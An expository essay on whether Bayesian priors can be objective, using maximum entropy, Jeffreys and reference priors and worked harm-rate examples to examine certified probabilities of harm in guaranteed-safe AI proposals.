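# Objective Bayesian priors and the search for an impersonal probability of AI harm

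## Where a prior enters a certified probability of harm

Objective Bayesianism holds that a person's evidence, together with a rule, fixes (or very nearly fixes) how probable that person should take a claim to be. Williamson (2005), in *Philosophies of Probability*, traces versions of this view from Jakob Bernoulli and Laplace through John Maynard Keynes to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who gave it its best-known modern form in 1957. Subjective Bayesians, by contrast, think two reasonable people can share all their evidence and still assign different probabilities.

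Philosophers and statisticians have long argued over whether a Bayesian prior, the probability distribution over hypotheses before the data come in, can be objective. The question now matters in practice because some researchers want to license AI systems based on a calculated probability that the system will cause harm. A Bayesian calculation of that probability requires a prior, so if the prior is someone's opinion, the safety certificate partly reflects that opinion.

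### The guaranteed-safe proposal

The most developed version of the idea is called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that a red team (people who try to provoke bad behaviour) can find a failure, but that finding none does not put a number on the risk. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of release. The paper takes civil engineering as its model. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. With quantitative assessments, society can demand a definite level of safety, such as a maximum yearly frequency for harms of each size.

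The proposal has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* determines whether the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a guarantee that outsiders can check.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives an example of a specification. It compares two runs of the same possible course of events drawn from the world model, one with the AI controller acting and one with it doing nothing. The specification requires that the probability that someone is harmed in the first run but would have been unharmed in the second stay below one in 10,000.

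At best, the guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification. It may also be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computer runs longer. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and count only the top three levels as giving strong guarantees. A level 9 verifier gives a "sound" bound, which the true probability of failure cannot exceed.

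The certified probability is relative to the world model, so a flawless verifier working from a wrong world model can still certify a dangerous system. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and respond that the world model should include uncertainty about itself. In their simplest illustration, the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, so a specification that holds over n steps in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Somebody has to supply ε, which is itself a probability, and if it is one in a thousand, the guarantee over a thousand steps is only about 37%.

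Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller, but for a system that deals with human users or a whole economy, the model probably has to come from data. In that case, the proposal uses a Bayesian world model, a probability distribution over many theories whose weights depend on the data and a prior. The formal definition of a guaranteed-safe system also allows a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. Verification can then require the system to be safe under every distribution in the set, which avoids relying on a single prior, but someone still has to choose which distributions to include.

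Certified bounds on harm are still an aspiration for the largest models. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) compare quantitative bounds to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, and report that current methods are neither common nor practical for frontier systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis of ARIA's programme, dated May 2026, Ammann judges that a timely international consensus on such "gatekeeper" checks has become less likely, and shifts the programme's emphasis to formal verification tools and societal resilience. The thesis still gives the bound on harm relative to doing nothing as an example of a specification.

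Narrower guarantees already work. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives sound upper bounds on the probability that a tool-using agent violates a security policy. The bounds hold however the uncertain conditions the policy depends on are correlated. Those conditions can include the output of a fallible component, such as a detector of personal information. A developer can measure how often the detector fails by running it many times, but nobody can measure a catastrophe rate that way.

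### Bayes' rule with two hypotheses

Even a simple inference from testing needs a prior as well as the test record. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles with no intervention from its test driver, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably less than one in a million miles. But if failures arrive independently at a constant rate of exactly one per million miles, the vehicle still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. That 37% is a *likelihood*, the probability of the data given a hypothesis. The word "probably" in the original inference refers to the probability of the hypothesis given the data, and deriving that from a likelihood requires a prior.

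Bayes' rule makes the step. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D).

P(H) is the prior and P(D | H) is the likelihood. The result, P(H | D), is the *posterior*, the probability of H given the data. The denominator, P(D), is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, and only ensures that the posteriors add up to one.

Let λ be an AI system's harm rate, the expected number of specified harms per system-year of operation. In this simplified example, either the design is good and λ is 0.001, or it is faulty and λ is 0.1. The system has run for 20 system-years without harm. If harms arrive independently at a constant rate, the likelihood of that record is e^(−20λ), or 0.980 for the good design and 0.135 for the faulty one. The regulator will license the system if the probability of harm in the next system-year is below 0.5%. Two assessors look at the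 same record and disagree only about how common faulty designs were to begin with.

| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a faulty design | 50% | 5% |
| Posterior probability of a faulty design | 12.1% | 0.7% |
| Probability of harm in the next system-year | 1.24% | 0.17% |
| Decision at a limit of 0.5% | refuse | license |

Both assessors' arithmetic is correct. The record divides both assessors' odds of a faulty design by the same factor, about seven, but they end up on opposite sides of the limit because they started with different prior odds.

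More data would help in this case. After roughly 30 more harm-free system-years, assessor A's figure would fall to the one B reports today, and both figures would keep falling towards the good design's 0.1%. They would fall fairly quickly because a faulty system would cause harm about once a decade, so a few harm-free decades are strong evidence that the system is not faulty. If both harm rates were a thousand times lower, the same shift in the odds would take a thousand times as many harm-free years.

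More ambitious designs use the same arithmetic. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action when its probability of harm is too high. They imagine a committee in which each member holds a theory of the world and one unknown member's theory is correct. A Bayesian committee averages its members' harm predictions, weighting each by the posterior probability of the member's theory. The correct member may be outvoted, so the paper looks for upper bounds on the probability of harm from cautious theories that remain plausible. These bounds depend on the prior having given the true theory some weight.

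Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a later design that depends more openly on the prior. Their system would estimate probabilities without any goal of its own. They call it honest in the sense that only the prior, the class of models and the data determine its target, not the consequences of its answers. An honest system can still be wrong, and they list a "bad prior" as one source of error. Their safety argument uses the posterior to judge harm, and leaves open whether the posterior reflects the real hazards. They also set aside, as a separate concern, the possibility that someone engineers the prior to steer the system towards harmful outcomes. They ask for a prior that is "broad and epistemically neutral", but subjective and objective Bayesians disagree about whether such a prior exists.

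### Two readings of the disagreement

A subjective Bayesian would say that assessors A and B are both entitled to their probabilities. On the strict version of this view, a person's probabilities only have to be coherent, which means obeying the laws of probability so that no one can construct a set of bets that the person is certain to lose. Williamson points out that this would allow someone to give heads a probability of zero while knowing that the coin is symmetrical and has come up heads about half the time. Many Bayesians therefore take a middle position, on which known frequencies and symmetries constrain the prior and the rest is left to judgement. Objective Bayesians want to remove all or nearly all of the remaining freedom, so that at most one of A and B can be right. They argue that in science, evidence ought to settle a disagreement about a hypothesis, which it may fail to do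 if the conclusion depends on a free choice of prior. Williamson, who is on the objective side, admits that this argument is inconclusive, since scientists may have overestimated how objective science is. And if several priors fit the evidence equally well, choosing one may be objective only in the sense that it follows a convention, like driving on the left. A regulator might still want such a convention to stop developers from choosing whichever prior favours them, though the resulting probability could still be inaccurate.

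The oldest rule for choosing the prior is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Laplace relied on it and Keynes named it. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) sorts Bayesians partly by whether they accept it. Objective Bayesians accept it, while moderate subjective Bayesians reject it but accept the Principal Principle, roughly the rule that people should match their probabilities to the chances they know. Hawthorne and co-authors had argued in 2015 that the Principal Principle entails the principle of indifference, which the 2017 paper denies. If the entailment held, the moderate position would be inconsistent, because accepting the Principal Principle would commit a person to indifference as well.

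Applying the principle of indifference to the two hypotheses above supports assessor A. Nothing in the description of the case favours either hypothesis, so each gets a probability of one half and the system stays unlicensed. Assessor B can object, but needs evidence, not just a hunch, that faulty designs are rare.

### Three tests and a running case

A probability is impersonal if it does not depend on the opinions of whoever computes it. A certified probability of harm has to pass three tests to qualify.

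*Uniqueness* requires that the same evidence give every assessor the same number. Indifference meets this requirement in the example only because the example supplies a fixed list of two hypotheses, whereas real assessors have to draw up the list themselves.

*Invariance* requires that the probability stay the same when the question is redescribed. Suppose a third assessor divides the faulty hypothesis in two, "faulty software" and "prone to misuse by operators", each with the same harm rate of 0.1. Indifference over three possibilities gives one third to each, which puts two thirds of the prior on a bad system. The probability of harm next year then rises from 1.24% to about 2.1%, although nobody has learned anything new about the system. The same problem arises with continuous quantities, since a prior that is uniform over the harm rate is not uniform over the mean time between harms. Bertrand's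 paradox about random chords of a circle is the classic example.

*Calibration* requires that the number agree with observed frequencies where there are any. If a regulator certifies many systems at a yearly harm probability of one in a thousand, about one in a thousand of them should cause the harm in a typical year. Without this requirement, a useless rule that always reported one in a million would pass the other two tests, uniqueness and invariance. Calibration is the hardest of the three to apply to catastrophes, because a harm that has never happened leaves few frequencies to check against.

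The tests need a case closer to what a regulator of advanced AI would face. An AI service has accumulated 100 failure-free system-years, say from fifty identical copies running for two years each. The limit is one catastrophic harm per million system-years, so λ must be no higher than 10⁻⁶. The record covers a ten-thousandth of the average time to a catastrophe for a service exactly at that limit. An assessor has to report the probability that the service meets the limit, or its expected harm rate. Under the same assumption of independent harms at a constant rate, the likelihood is e^(−100λ), and assessors who accept that assumption will agree on it. They still need a prior over λ, and they can't determine which one to use from the service's record.

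## Maximum entropy: assume nothing beyond the stated evidence

An assessor who wants to keep opinion out of the prior over λ needs a rule for turning any other information about the service into probabilities. Edwin Jaynes proposed one in *Prior Probabilities* (1968). He started from the plausible requirement that two people with the same relevant prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. Subjective Bayesians don't accept this requirement. Jaynes, who wanted an "impersonalistic" theory, thought their kind of probability "belongs to the field of psychology and has no place in applied statistics".

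Maximum entropy can still use expert judgement. If an engineer judges a machine's reliability from calculations of stress and wear, Jaynes counts that judgement as equal to anything learned from a random experiment. The statistician should use the facts behind the judgement.

Those facts have to be what Jaynes calls *testable* information, meaning that for any proposed distribution, one can determine whether it agrees with them. For example, "The average of X is 2" is testable, but "Jones was pleased at the suggestion that X might exceed 100" is not, even if Jones has excellent judgement. A safety team's unease about a new AI model is also not testable until somebody turns it into a number.

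Testable information is usually consistent with many probability distributions. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the one with the greatest entropy, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n outcomes are equally probable. Jaynes introduced the principle in his 1957 paper *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, where he described the result as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The rationale is that a less even distribution would favour some outcomes without evidence.

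If an assessor knows only the list of possibilities, the uniform distribution has the greatest entropy, so the principle of indifference is a special case of maximum entropy. Assessor B's 5% would follow from a constraint, such as a known 5% fault rate among comparable designs.

### The derivation, and a die that averages 4.5

Suppose a quantity f takes the value f_i in outcome i, and its average has to equal F. The standard technique attaches an unknown weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint and looks for the point where small changes in the probabilities stop changing the total:

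L = −Σ p_i log p_i − α(Σ p_i − 1) − β(Σ p_i f_i − F).

Setting the derivative with respect to each p_i to zero gives −log p_i − 1 − α − βf_i = 0, and therefore

p_i = e^(−βf_i) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(−βf_i).

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and the requirement that the average equal F determines β. Because entropy is concave, this solution is the only maximum. A second known average would add a second term to the exponent.

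Jaynes's best-known example is a die known only to average 4.5, whereas a fair die averages 3.5. The maximum-entropy solution has β ≈ −0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one fewer spot.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Maximum entropy, average 4.5 | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |

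The entropy falls from 1.79 to 1.61. A die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, also averages 4.5, but its entropy is 0.69. Choosing that distribution would rule out four faces without evidence.

### When the frequencies match

Jaynes also argued that these probabilities should resemble frequencies. Among all possible sequences of M rolls with the right average, some sets of frequencies can arise from far more sequences than others, and the set with the greatest entropy can arise from the most. It can arise from roughly e^(M × the difference in entropy) times as many sequences as another set, so in 1,000 rolls, a difference of 0.02 gives it about 500 million times as many. This argument counts every sequence equally, so it relies on indifference between sequences.

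Jaynes says the maximum-entropy frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely ones if the assessor has included all the constraints that actually operate in the experiment. The assessor cannot use the mathematics to check whether this condition holds.

Jaynes's own historical example is Josiah Willard Gibbs's statistical mechanics, which he reads as maximum entropy with a fixed average energy. By 1900, its predictions of heat capacities had proved wrong. Real systems had less entropy than the theory predicted because it omitted the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels. This was an early clue to quantum theory, and Jaynes concluded that the principle is most useful when it fails. That attitude is reasonable for a physicist, who can measure the heat capacity again, but a regulator may discover a missing constraint only through the catastrophe that regulation was meant to prevent.

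Jaynes expected good predictions only for quantities on which the maximum-entropy distribution is sharply peaked. Statistical mechanics has such quantities because it deals with enormous numbers of microscopic states. If a distribution put 99.99% of its probability on a narrow interval, he would give the prediction "a very high (but not necessarily 99.99 percent) reliability". A certificate for one catastrophe per million system-years depends on getting probabilities right that are even smaller than the 0.01% outside that interval.

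### Continuous quantities need a base measure

A harm rate can take any value in a range, so the sum in the definition of entropy has to become an integral. The obvious candidate, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, gives different answers depending on whether x is the rate or its logarithm. Jaynes instead starts with discrete points and lets them get closer together, which leads to

H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)] dx.

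Here m(x) is the *base measure*, proportional to the density of the points. The solution becomes p(x) = m(x) e^(−βf(x)) / Z. When the assessor changes the parameterization, p and m change together and the conclusions stay the same.

However, if the assessor knows only the range of x, there is no exponential term and p is proportional to m. The base measure is therefore the prior of someone who knows only the range, and maximum entropy can't supply it. Jaynes says this too, as does Hunter (2013), whose *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference* defends the method as a rule for revising existing probabilities.

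In the running case, suppose an assessor knows only that λ lies between 10⁻⁹ and 1 per system-year. The prior probability that the service meets its limit of 10⁻⁶ is about one in a million if m is constant in λ, but one in three if m is constant in the logarithm of λ.

Jaynes's remedy is to look for symmetries, as he did with Bertrand's paradox. Two observers whose clocks run at different speeds get different numbers for the rate of the same process. If both are completely ignorant of the time scale, they are in the same state of knowledge and should use the same form of prior. The only such form is proportional to 1/λ, which is constant in log λ. This is an argument for the second answer, but the 1/λ prior is improper, since its total weight over all positive rates is infinite. The assessor has to cut it off somewhere, and lowering the bottom of the range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² raises the answer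 from one third to one half. A failure-free record doesn't supply a lower cutoff, because it is no evidence against arbitrarily small rates.

### One average loss, two tails

The choice of constraints can matter even more than the base measure. Let X be the loss from an incident, in units of the smallest loss that counts, so X is at least 1, and let the base measure m be constant in X. If one assessor fixes the average of X at 2, the maximum entropy distribution is an exponential shifted to start at 1. If another fixes the average of log X at 1/2 instead, the distribution is a power law, because e^(−β log x) equals x^(−β).

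| | Average of X fixed at 2 | Average of log X fixed at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Density | e^(−(x−1)) | 2/x³ |
| Average of X | 2 | 2 |
| Average of log X | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Probability that X exceeds 2 | 37% | 25% |
| Probability that X exceeds 100 | about 10⁻⁴³ | 10⁻⁴ |

The average loss is the same in both columns, but the probability of a loss above 100 differs by a factor of about 10³⁹. The first assessor would consider such a loss practically impossible, while the second would expect one in every 10,000 incidents.

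Fixing the average logarithm is a fairly ordinary constraint, since it is the same as fixing the geometric mean. Visser (2012), in *Zipf's law, power laws, and maximum entropy*, shows that for whole-number quantities this constraint alone produces a power law. *The common patterns of nature* (2009) treats the geometric mean as a natural constraint, but notes that some physicists apparently don't, and prefer to change the definition of entropy to keep the arithmetic mean.

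Jaynes has an answer if both averages in the second column are true. The power law has the greatest entropy of all distributions whose average logarithm is 1/2, and its ordinary average is already 2, so someone who knew both averages would choose it. Jaynes describes a similar case in which Mr B knows one more average than Mr A. Both apply the principle correctly, and they get different distributions. On this view, 10⁻⁴³ is the right answer for someone who knows only that the average loss is 2. But that person can't tell from the calculation that the missing fact matters so much.

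Jaynes would reply that assessors aren't free to pick constraints, because they must use all of what they know and nothing else. Caticha's *Entropic Inference* (2012) makes this more precise by distinguishing knowing the value of an average from knowing that the average is relevant to the problem. Thermodynamics identifies energy as the relevant quantity, even when nobody knows its average value. If an assessor knows an average but has no reason to think it captures what matters, maximum entropy still gives the best prediction available, but Caticha says there is no guarantee that it will be good. An assessor of AI losses would usually be in this weaker position, because no theory comparable to thermodynamics identifies which average governs their severity.

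People usually know only a sample average from a limited number of observations, and equating it with the expected value is an extra step. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that there are other ways to turn data into constraints, and finds Jaynes's argument for the usual one unsatisfactory. Caticha agrees that equating the two is dangerous for small samples. The same loss data also give sample averages for the squares, cubes and logarithms of the losses, and the data alone don't show which average to use as the constraint. When theory does identify the right quantity, Caticha treats its expected value as unknown and estimates the multiplier β by Bayes' rule, which requires a prior over β.

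The two columns of the table also differ for small losses, so an assessor with enough recorded losses, usually a hundred, could choose between them by checking the fit. But a good fit among small losses is weak evidence about losses a hundred times larger, where the mechanism may be different. Visser warns that if the constraints can be chosen freely, the method can fit almost anything and so "can predict almost nothing".

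### Why entropy?

So far the measure of evenness has been −Σ p log p, but there are others. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to show that this one is the only acceptable choice, by setting out what any consistent method for updating a distribution on new averages should do:

- It should give a single answer.
- The answer should not depend on the coordinates.
- An assessor should be able to treat a separate group of outcomes on its own or as part of the whole, with the same result.
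- The same should hold for independent information about independent systems.

They concluded that the only method meeting all four conditions is to maximise entropy relative to the starting distribution.

Hunter doubts the condition about groups of outcomes. If someone learns that a coin's physical probability of heads is 2/3, the condition implies that the probability that the coin came from the US Mint, given that it lands heads on the next flip, should not change. Yet the bias is surely evidence that the coin did not come from the Mint. Hunter believes that defenders can answer the example, but says their argument would be circular if they accepted the condition because maximum entropy satisfies it and then used it to prove maximum entropy.

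Uffink (1997) raises a more damaging objection in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* Uffink argues that the uniqueness proofs either contain errors or assume too much, and that a family of measures, the Rényi entropies, satisfies the reasonable part of the conditions. A Rényi entropy has the form log(Σ p^q) / (1 − q) and approaches the ordinary entropy as q approaches 1. Researchers still disagree about this. Korbel and Jizba (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, also find that the Shore–Johnson conditions allow a wider class. On the other side, *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) objects to Rényi entropy on the grounds given in its title, and Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, maintains that the logarithmic form is the unique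 tool for updating. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) adds an axiom that selects the Rényi family.

The choice of entropy can greatly change the estimated probability of severe losses. If the first assessor, whose evidence is that the average loss is 2, maximises the Rényi entropy with q = 2/3, the result is exactly the power law 2/x³. The probability of a loss above 100 then rises from 10⁻⁴³ to 10⁻⁴ on the same evidence. Visser would probably object that these entropies produce power laws only because power laws are built into their definition. He calls Shannon's entropy, the ordinary one, "by far the best motivated". That seems fair, but it is a weaker claim than "the only consistent choice", and the argument for keeping the assessor's preferences out relied on the stronger claim.

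*Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) traces the uniqueness result to an assumption of strong independence between systems, which often fails when systems are highly correlated. Jaynes similarly argues that an assessor with no information about correlations between trials should not assume any. For the fifty identical copies in the running case, that would mean treating their failures as independent. But identical copies share their flaws, and one unusual input could cause all of them to fail together. An assessor who knows this has to find a way to express it as a constraint, or the calculation will leave it out.

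### The conflict with Bayes' rule

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that maximum entropy conflicts with the ordinary rules of probability. A three-sided die illustrates the problem. With no information, each face gets a probability of 33.3%. If the assessor then learns that the die averages 2.5, the probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 become 11.6%, 26.8% and 61.6%. An average of 1.5 gives the same figures in reverse, so the probability of a 2 drops to 26.8% in both cases. It stays at 33.3% if the average is exactly 2, and no average can raise it.

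A Bayesian assessor's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after learning the new fact, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If learning the average roll can only lower the middle face's probability or leave it unchanged, then 1/3 was too high to begin with, unless the assessor was already certain that the average roll would be exactly 2.

Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, deny that there is an inconsistency, arguing that "the average is 2" and "there is no reason to prefer any face" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answers that this assumes the principle under dispute, since the first statement gives a fact about the die and the second means that there are no facts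 to go on. Friedman adds that the problem is that the revisions go in only one direction, not that the two distributions coincide.

Friedman has the stronger argument here, as a fully Bayesian calculation shows. The calculation starts with a uniform prior over all possible three-sided dice. The discussion of *Putting in the Numbers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out that learning the average is 2.5 gives the faces probabilities of 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. The same method gives the middle face a probability of 1/2 if the average is exactly 2. The possible increases in the middle face's probability balance the possible decreases, so the starting value of 1/3 is coherent. But the calculation needs a prior over dice, and somebody had to choose the uniform one.

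Later defenders mostly try to limit what the principle applies to. Caticha attributes the paradox to confusing ignorance of the value of a relevant average with ignorance of which averages are relevant. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, accept that updating by such methods can be incoherent, but interpret Jaynes in a way that makes his own use of them coherent. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld developed the objection further in the 1980s. He also showed that the maximum-entropy answer can change with the list of possibilities even when every list satisfies the same constraints, a problem the method shares with the older principle of indifference.

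### What the rule gives the assessor of the running case

To get a maximum entropy prior for λ, the assessor might take m constant in λ and fix the prior mean at some value μ. The result is an exponential distribution with density e^(−λ/μ)/μ. Updating this prior by Bayes' rule is simple, because 100 failure-free system-years add 100 to 1/μ.

After the record is included, the probability that the service meets its limit is about 0.02% if μ is one in a hundred and about 63% if μ is one in a million. The record hardly matters in the second case because it adds only 100 to a million.

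The method passes the uniqueness test only in the sense Jaynes promised, which is that two assessors who agree on μ, the base measure and the entropy will get exactly the same answer. This has some practical value, because a regulator could require a developer to list the averages behind a certificate and the evidence for each, and then argue about those. The method can't yet pass the calibration test. In physics, experimenters could compare its predictions with measurements and find out when a constraint was missing. Nobody has measured μ for catastrophic harms from AI services, and 100 years without a failure wouldn't be enough to distinguish a μ of one in a million from a μ of one in a billion.

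## Jeffreys and reference priors: derive the prior from the statistical model

The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had already proposed a rule that gives a prior to someone who knows only the range of λ, which maximum entropy could not do. His rule derives the prior from the likelihood, which the assessor needs anyway. Two assessors who agree that harms arrive independently at a constant rate, and agree on how long to watch for them, get the same prior even if they agree on nothing else.

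From Laplace until the 1920s, most statisticians used a constant prior for whichever parameter they had chosen to work with. Berger, Bernardo and Sun show in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism* how the answer then depends on the choice of parameter, which is the fault Jeffreys wanted to fix. After 5 failures in 30 trials, a prior that is constant in the failure probability θ gives an expected failure probability of 18.8%, while a prior that is constant in arcsin √θ gives 17.7%. That difference hardly matters, but with no failures in 30 trials, the first prior gives 3.1%, about twice the 1.6% from the second.

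### Fisher information and Jeffreys's rule

Some parameter values are easier to tell apart than others. In 500 trials, a failure probability of 1% would produce about 5 failures and a probability of 3% would produce about 15, so the data would usually tell them apart. Probabilities of 50% and 52% would produce about 250 and 260 failures, and chance variation of about 11 either way would hide the difference.

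*Fisher information* measures this. It is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at θ:

I(θ) = E[−∂² log p(x | θ) / ∂θ²],

where E averages over the data x that would arise if θ were the true value. A sharply curved log-likelihood means that the data count strongly against neighbouring values. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to √I(θ).

LaMont and Wiggins (2015), in *An objective prior that unifies objective Bayes and information-based inference*, describe the Jeffreys prior as a density of distinguishable hypotheses. On this reading, Jeffreys's rule applies the principle of indifference to hypotheses that an observer could tell apart using data. Because more observations make more hypotheses distinguishable, they conclude that an objective prior should change with the sample size. This change matters only when an assessor compares models with different numbers of parameters.

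For the running case, suppose a service causes x harms in t system-years. The log-likelihood is −λt + x log λ plus a constant, and the negative of its second derivative is x/λ². The expected value of x is λt, so the Fisher information is t/λ and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to λ^(−1/2).

For a failure probability θ per trial, let x be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood is x log θ + (1 − x) log(1 − θ), so

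I(θ) = θ/θ² + (1 − θ)/(1 − θ)² = 1/[θ(1 − θ)].

The Jeffreys prior is therefore proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2), which is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. It has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a success to the data, so after x failures in n trials the expected failure probability is (x + 1/2)/(n + 1).

### Why a change of parameter makes no difference

Let φ be a smooth one-to-one function of θ, such as its logarithm. By the chain rule,

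∂ log p/∂φ = (∂ log p/∂θ) × (dθ/dφ).

In smooth models, the Fisher information also equals the average square of this first derivative. Squaring both sides and averaging gives

I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², and so √I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|.

The last expression is the usual formula for converting a density in θ into a density in φ. So an assessor who applies the rule directly to φ gets the same prior as one who applies it to θ and then converts.

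The mean time between harms, τ = 1/λ, is an example. Its Fisher information is (t/λ) × (dλ/dτ)² = t/τ³, so the rule gives τ^(−3/2). Converting λ^(−1/2) to a prior on τ gives the same result. The rule improves on the constant prior, and within a fixed one-parameter model it passes the invariance test for any such change of parameter.

The λ^(−1/2) prior is improper because its total weight over high rates is infinite. However, a failure-free record makes high rates improbable, so the posterior's total weight is finite. In the running case of 100 system-years, the posterior expected harm rate is 0.005 per system-year, 5,000 times the limit.

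### Reference priors

The Spanish statistician José Bernardo took a different route in 1979. If a prior should contribute as little as possible, the data should contribute as much as possible. The expected information from an experiment is

∫ p(x) [ ∫ p(θ | x) log( p(θ | x) / π(θ) ) dθ ] dx,

where π is the prior. The inner integral, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far data x move the assessor from the prior to the posterior. The outer one averages over the data the assessor expects to see. A prior already concentrated near one value leaves little for the data to add.

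Maximising the expected information about θ from a single experiment works badly, because the prior that does so usually puts all its weight on a few separate values, which shift with the sample size. Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the whole experiment k times and letting k grow without limit, so that the data would eventually supply all the missing information about θ. A *reference prior* maximises this missing information.

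The missing information is infinite for a continuous parameter, so Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, define the reference prior in a way that avoids this problem. They compare priors over bounded ranges of θ and require the reference prior to yield at least as much expected information as any rival as k grows. They also require a proper posterior (one with a finite integral) for every possible data set, and that posterior must, on average, barely change when the prior is cut off at very wide bounds.

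In smooth one-parameter models, the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior, so two different arguments lead to λ^(−1/2) for a harm rate λ observed over a fixed period. The reference method also covers some models where Jeffreys's rule fails. For instance, if observations are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum θ, the Fisher information does not exist, but the reference prior is 1/θ.

The requirement of a finite posterior excludes some cases. In one mixture model from the 2009 paper, each observation has a 50% chance of coming from a known source and a 50% chance of coming from a source centred on an unknown θ. All the observations might have come from the known source, so no data set can make very large values of θ negligible. Both the constant prior and the Jeffreys prior then give infinite posteriors, and Berger and colleagues say the problem has no natural objective prior. A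 failure mode that might never have been active during testing poses a similar difficulty.

### Berger's case for public defaults

James Berger, who has done much to develop reference priors, doesn't claim that they are free of human choice. In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (2004), he considers a completely coherent objective method out of reach. Statisticians can often find the best objective prior for a well-defined problem, but elsewhere the most they can hope for is a convention. In their later chapter, Berger and colleagues write that "there is no unambiguous objectivity", and recommend priors that carry little information and perform well, which the profession can then agree to use.

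Berger argues that drug regulators have good reason not to build the opinions of a trial's scientists into the analysis, because most of those scientists work for the company that makes the drug. The same reasoning applies to AI developers' opinions of their own systems. Berger makes an exception for medical devices, where subjective priors are arguably essential.

He also argues that reliable expert priors are hard to get. In a study of vehicle fuel economy with about 3,000 parameters, his team questioned statistically sophisticated engineers about parameters with almost no data. The engineers were far too confident, and their priors hardly ever overlapped. The team used objective priors for the great majority of the parameters, including the most politically contentious ones.

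These are good reasons for a public default, but they don't show that the default is accurate. Berger admits that the choice of model usually affects the answer much more than the choice of prior. He sets model choice aside partly because data can test a model. That defence is weaker for catastrophic harm, because a record with no harms can't do much to test the assumption that harms arrive independently at a constant rate. He also openly defends the word "objective" partly as marketing, because he thinks statisticians hurt their field by giving its methods unattractive names.

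### Coverage as a check

The strongest evidence for these priors is how well they perform in repeated use. A Bayesian 95% interval contains the parameter with posterior probability 95%. Its *coverage* is how often intervals constructed the same way would contain the true value over many repetitions. If the coverage is also 95%, even someone who rejects the prior has a reason to trust the interval.

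Priors that look neutral can fail this check badly. Berger and colleagues discuss an example from Fraser, Monette and Ng in which θ is an unknown positive whole number. The observation x is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1, or half of θ rounded down. Under a constant prior, the statement "θ is either 2x or 2x + 1" has a posterior probability of two thirds, but it is true only when x is half of θ rounded down, which happens one third of the time whatever θ is. A prior proportional to 1/θ corrects the error.

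A safety certificate requires a one-sided bound. In smooth one-parameter models, the coverage of such a bound approaches the stated probability under almost any prior, with an error that shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the sample size. With the Jeffreys prior the error shrinks like 1/n, and Berger and colleagues report that no other prior achieves this.

In Berger's example, a psychiatrist, Douglas Mossman, wanted an interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease, which depends on three probabilities estimated from data. Berger suggested using the Jeffreys prior for each. In simulations with samples of 20, the resulting 95% interval missed the true value on each side between 2.2% and 2.9% of the time, against an ideal of 2.5%. The miss rates of a standard log-odds interval ranged from 0.03% to 4.4%. The Bayesian intervals were also shorter on average.

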